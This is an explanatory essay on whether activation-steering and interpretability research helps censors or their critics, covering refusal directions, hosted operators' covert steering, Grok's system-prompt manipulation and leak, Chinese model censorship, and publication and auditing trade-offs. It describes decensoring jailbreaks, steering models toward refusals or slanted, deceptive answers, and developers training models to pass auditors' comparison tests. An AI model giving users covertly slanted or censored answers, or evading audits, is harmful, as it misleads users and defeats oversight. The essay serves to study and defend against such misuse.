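1. A direction that weakens refusal also strengthens it when someone reverses the sign.
2. The company that hosts a model controls the computation, and its users don't.
3. Steering is cheap and reversible, and an operator can set it differently for each user.
4. Publishing a method gives it to everyone, including governments that censor.

If all four are true, a paper on removing censorship also explains how to impose it, and the operator of a hosted service can use that explanation while the service's users can't.

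Cyberey and Evans raise much of this in their paper's ethics statement. They say their technique works regardless of the purpose of the censorship or the reason for evading it. A dissident could use it to read politically censored material, or a criminal to get phishing messages written. Their example of a vendor who steers by type of customer comes from the same statement, which compares the practice to search engines' safety settings.

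Such a vendor would need very little equipment. It already has some information about each account, so it could look up a steering strength for that type of user and apply it while the model runs. A direction for one layer of Qwen3-8B takes up about 8 kilobytes at the usual precision. People can usually see a search engine's safety setting and often change it, but the vendor would not have to show users the steering setting.

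Cyberey and Evans still think this kind of research does more good than harm. They want it published openly because otherwise only companies and governments would have it.

### Turning refusal down and up

Cyberey and Evans used the same direction to make models refuse far fewer harmful requests and, with the sign reversed, far more ordinary ones. But reducing refusal is more useful to a critic than increasing it is to a censor. The critic gets an answer to a forbidden question and may not care that the model has also become readier to answer others. The censor gets a chatbot that also refuses ordinary requests, such as those for recipes. To avoid that, the censor has to add a rule to detect the forbidden subject, and such rules are fallible.

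Weakening refusal may also be easier than strengthening it. When Raj limited how much general ability a model could lose, steering against refusal lowered the average refusal score in free writing from 2.62 to 2.25, while steering towards refusal did not raise it. The test used only 24 prompts and one AI judge, so the evidence is modest.

A censor willing to accept an unreliable model might have more success. Bas and Novak found that steering raised hallucination, the tendency to make things up, by over 60 points more than prompting did on a 100-point scale. They call this a potential adversarial risk. But causing hallucination would be a clumsy way to hide one event, since users would also get invented answers about everything else.

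### Whom the safety statements have in mind

Many papers on steering include a short statement about misuse, and most of these statements focus on people who attack a model from outside. Abdullaev and colleagues worry that their method could bypass refusals or draw out harmful behaviour, but they don't mention censorship. *Selective Steering* (2026) offers the reassurance that steering requires access to a model's internals, so nobody can apply it through an API alone. This limit does restrict users, including critics of a censored service, but the company running the API has full access and can still use steering to censor the model.

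*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) likewise points out that its method enables no new attacks on closed models. The main risk it considers is that someone might remove the safety mechanisms from an open model, and it argues that simpler edits and further training already do this. The argument is sound, but it doesn't address developers who misuse their own models.

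Some statements describe misuses closer to censorship. Raj names amplified refusal as a possible misuse, and *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) names both induced refusals and incorrect answers. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), which deals with models that fill in several tokens at once, warns that someone with white-box access could make answers biased or deceptive while keeping them fluent, in ways that simple prompting can't. That description fits a slanted answer. The same statement lists content moderation as a legitimate use, and a government censor would probably call its own work content moderation.

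Other statements are general enough to fit almost any paper on steering. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the technique could induce undesirable behaviours, and *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that it could strengthen harmful ones. *DUNE* (2026) concludes that its risks need no mitigation beyond standard responsible practice.

*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) partly blames the conferences for this. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lets researchers use a stock sentence about the social effects of their work when those effects are well established. The paper also cites an analysis of such statements from another large conference in 2020, which found that most were superficial and focused on benefits. Ball and Hackemann want researchers to consider deliberate misuse by developers and states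 as well as by outsiders.

### What censors are known to use

Ball and Hackemann also collected documented cases of censorship and manipulation, and sorted them by the stage at which someone intervened. Before training, Chinese companies filter out problematic text, and the *People's Daily* has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for models to learn from. In later training, the regulator reportedly requires each company to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Companies also use filters while a service is running. *Financial Times* journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large replace an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal.

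Their main case outside China is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk publicly promised to fix answers he disagreed with, and Grok later promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Its behaviour apparently changed because of updates to its system prompt. Some of these updates, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", also led Grok to praise Hitler.

None of these cases involves activation steering. When Ball and Hackemann discuss control at run time, they mean system prompts and filters. The studies of Chinese models by Ablove, Frank, Qiu and their colleagues don't document a case either. This research therefore contains no known example of a state or company using activation steering to censor a public service. That is limited evidence that none exists, because the studies of Chinese models weren't designed to detect steering. Ablove and colleagues,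 for example, watched network traffic, where a steered answer would look like any other.

Companies have shown that hosting steered models for the public is practical. For one day in May 2024, Anthropic let people chat with a version of Claude in which it had strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model mentioned the bridge in nearly every answer. Goodfire, an interpretability company, later offered customers access to open models whose features they could strengthen or weaken. Neither example is evidence of censorship, since Anthropic announced what it had done and Goodfire's customers chose the settings themselves.

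### Why a censor might switch

Computing overhead is unlikely to decide whether interpretability research helps censors more than their critics. Abdullaev and colleagues timed a model on 50 prompts and found that ordinary steering increased the total from 11.44 to 11.48 seconds, or 0.35%. But a sentence in a system prompt also adds little computation, and an operator can remove it as quickly as steering. Ball and Hackemann rate system prompts as the easiest kind of control to deploy, but also as superficial, because the model's knowledge stays intact. Steering towards refusal is superficial for the same reason.

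Secrecy is a better reason to switch to steering. In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. If the company had used a steering rule instead, there would have been no text for the model to repeat. But training a slant into the weights also leaves no prompt to leak, and several Chinese models already have such a slant. Steering would therefore most help operators who can't risk a leaked prompt and want to add or remove a restriction quickly, without retraining.

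Ball and Hackemann suggest that a company selling in many countries may apply the strictest country's rules to everyone, because training a separate model for each region is expensive. Steering would let the company keep one model and restrict it only where the law demands. Fewer people would then get censored answers, but foreign researchers, who have found much of the known censorship in Chinese models, would be testing the unrestricted version. Filters and system prompts can already vary by country, so steering would only make this easier.

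### What critics gain

Interpretability helps critics answer a common excuse from companies, that a model omits a fact because of a gap in its training data. If the same model supplies the fact correctly and in detail when steered, the excuse fails. For example, Cyberey and Evans steered a small DeepSeek model into discussing Tiananmen, though critics still need to check such answers for errors.

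Critics have also achieved larger practical results with these methods than anyone has shown for topic suppression. The method in *Refusal Steering*, for example, removed political refusals much more cleanly than it added them. Auditors have gained new probes and ways of comparing models.

However, comparing published successes exaggerates the critics' lead, because university groups publish their work on decensoring models, while a company that hides a scandal for a minister would want to keep it secret. Researchers have also put much more effort into removing political censorship than into testing how well an operator could add it.

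Interpretability research gives some help to both censors and critics, but neither depends on it. Without published steering methods, censors could still use training, prompts and filters. Critics could still use matched questions and persistence, as well as two of their most effective methods, rewording questions and retraining the model on honest answers.

### Downloaded models and hosted services

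Interpretability research helps critics more than censors when the critics have the model's weights, because they can alter the model and share the result. The developer can't recall a decensored version once others have downloaded it.

The weights are harder to get in some places than in others. As Ball and Hackemann note, Chinese authorities blocked Hugging Face in 2023, so the people with the most to gain from a decensored model have more trouble downloading one. Large models also need expensive computers.

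Interpretability research helps the censor more when the model runs on a hosted service, because the operator can use any published method while users can only type prompts. A critic can download the open version of the same model and show that it was trained to censor, which is useful evidence about the service. But this doesn't change the answers the service gives other people.

Open weights can also help a censor who has never trained a model. Suppose a telephone company in an authoritarian state offers its customers a chatbot built on an American open model that discusses the government frankly. If the company lacks the skill or money to retrain the model, its engineers could use a published conditional-steering method and a few hundred example prompts to try to make it refuse questions about the opposition. A system prompt and a keyword list might work as well, but steering would be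 harder for customers to bypass by rewording their questions. The model's openness would protect only customers who ran it themselves.

### Arguments over publication

Researchers have debated for years whether to publish interpretability results, mostly for reasons unrelated to censorship. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares supports the research but argues that researchers should keep private any results that could make AI systems much more capable. He suggests sharing those results within a trusted network across organisations and admits that secrecy slows research. He mainly wants people to accept that there is a trade-off.

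*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a published account of how a model refuses dangerous requests can help attackers write prompts that avoid the mechanism. The survey advises researchers to weigh the harm before publishing such details, withhold them if the harm is serious enough, and give developers time to fix a flaw before announcing it. It also rejects dual use as a reason to restrict interpretability research in general, because openness lets outsiders check results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

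Telling the developer first works badly for political censorship, though it makes sense when the developer is trying to protect the public. If a researcher finds a phrasing that gets a hosted chatbot to discuss a banned event, privately warning the company helps it block that phrasing. Publishing the phrasing would also alert the company, but users would get some benefit before the fix. With a downloaded model, researchers can publish a decensoring method and it will keep working on copies people already have, because the developer can't update them.

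Disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders, but Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that nobody can assume the same of AI research. The result depends on factors such as whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would have discovered the method anyway.

Withholding papers on basic steering would now achieve almost nothing. The technique consists of subtracting one average from another, and a censor with competent engineers would probably have discovered it without help. But chatbot users can't install anything that removes the operator's steering, as they could install a patch for a software flaw. Publication helps them only indirectly, by telling auditors, journalists and lawmakers what to look for.

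The argument for secrecy would be stronger for a method that could remove one event from a model's knowledge, leave related history intact, withstand attempts to recover the facts, and go undetected when the model is compared with earlier weights. No published method has been shown to do all this for a political event. A researcher who developed one would give censors something they don't already have, and Cyberey and Evans's case for openness would need more support than it does for a simple refusal direction.

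Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, because safeguards also protect people from chatbots that encourage suicide or help criminals. They also set out the opposing view, that adults should decide for themselves what to read and that jailbreaks, the prompts that get past a model's restrictions, are a kind of "freedom insurance", as VPNs are for people behind a firewall. Anyone who accepts this view should worry at least as much about research on better filters and jailbreak defences as about interpretability research. Censors already use filters, and Ball and Hackemann point out that more accurate classifiers make censorship more effective.

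### Choosing what to release

Researchers can publish some of their work and withhold the rest. *Steering Without Breaking*, for example, describes its method but releases no steering tools for harmful attributes. Withholding these tools may stop a casual user, but it would hardly slow down an operator, who can compute a new direction from example prompts in an afternoon and needs a separate one for each model anyway.

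Publishing a detection method alongside a suppression method would be more useful. Researchers who propose a better way to remove a concept already have to test how much of it remains. They could publish the probes and prompts from those tests, report whether a comparison with the original weights exposes the edit, and measure the damage to related subjects. Auditors would then have a starting point when the method appeared in a real product.

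Detection methods can also help censors. A developer who knows how auditors compare two versions of a model can train the new version to pass their tests, as Petrowitsch and colleagues showed with planted behaviours. Keeping some test questions private would help, as long as other researchers could still check the method.

Ball and Hackemann propose a shared set of tests for suppressed information and political bias in chatbots. Existing tests mostly cover single countries or the left–right divide, so the two want new ones that cover politics worldwide, include authoritarian views, and are updated as events change. Since these tests need only questions and answers, outsiders could run them on any chatbot without the operator's cooperation. The tests could show that an answer was missing, but not whether steering was the cause.
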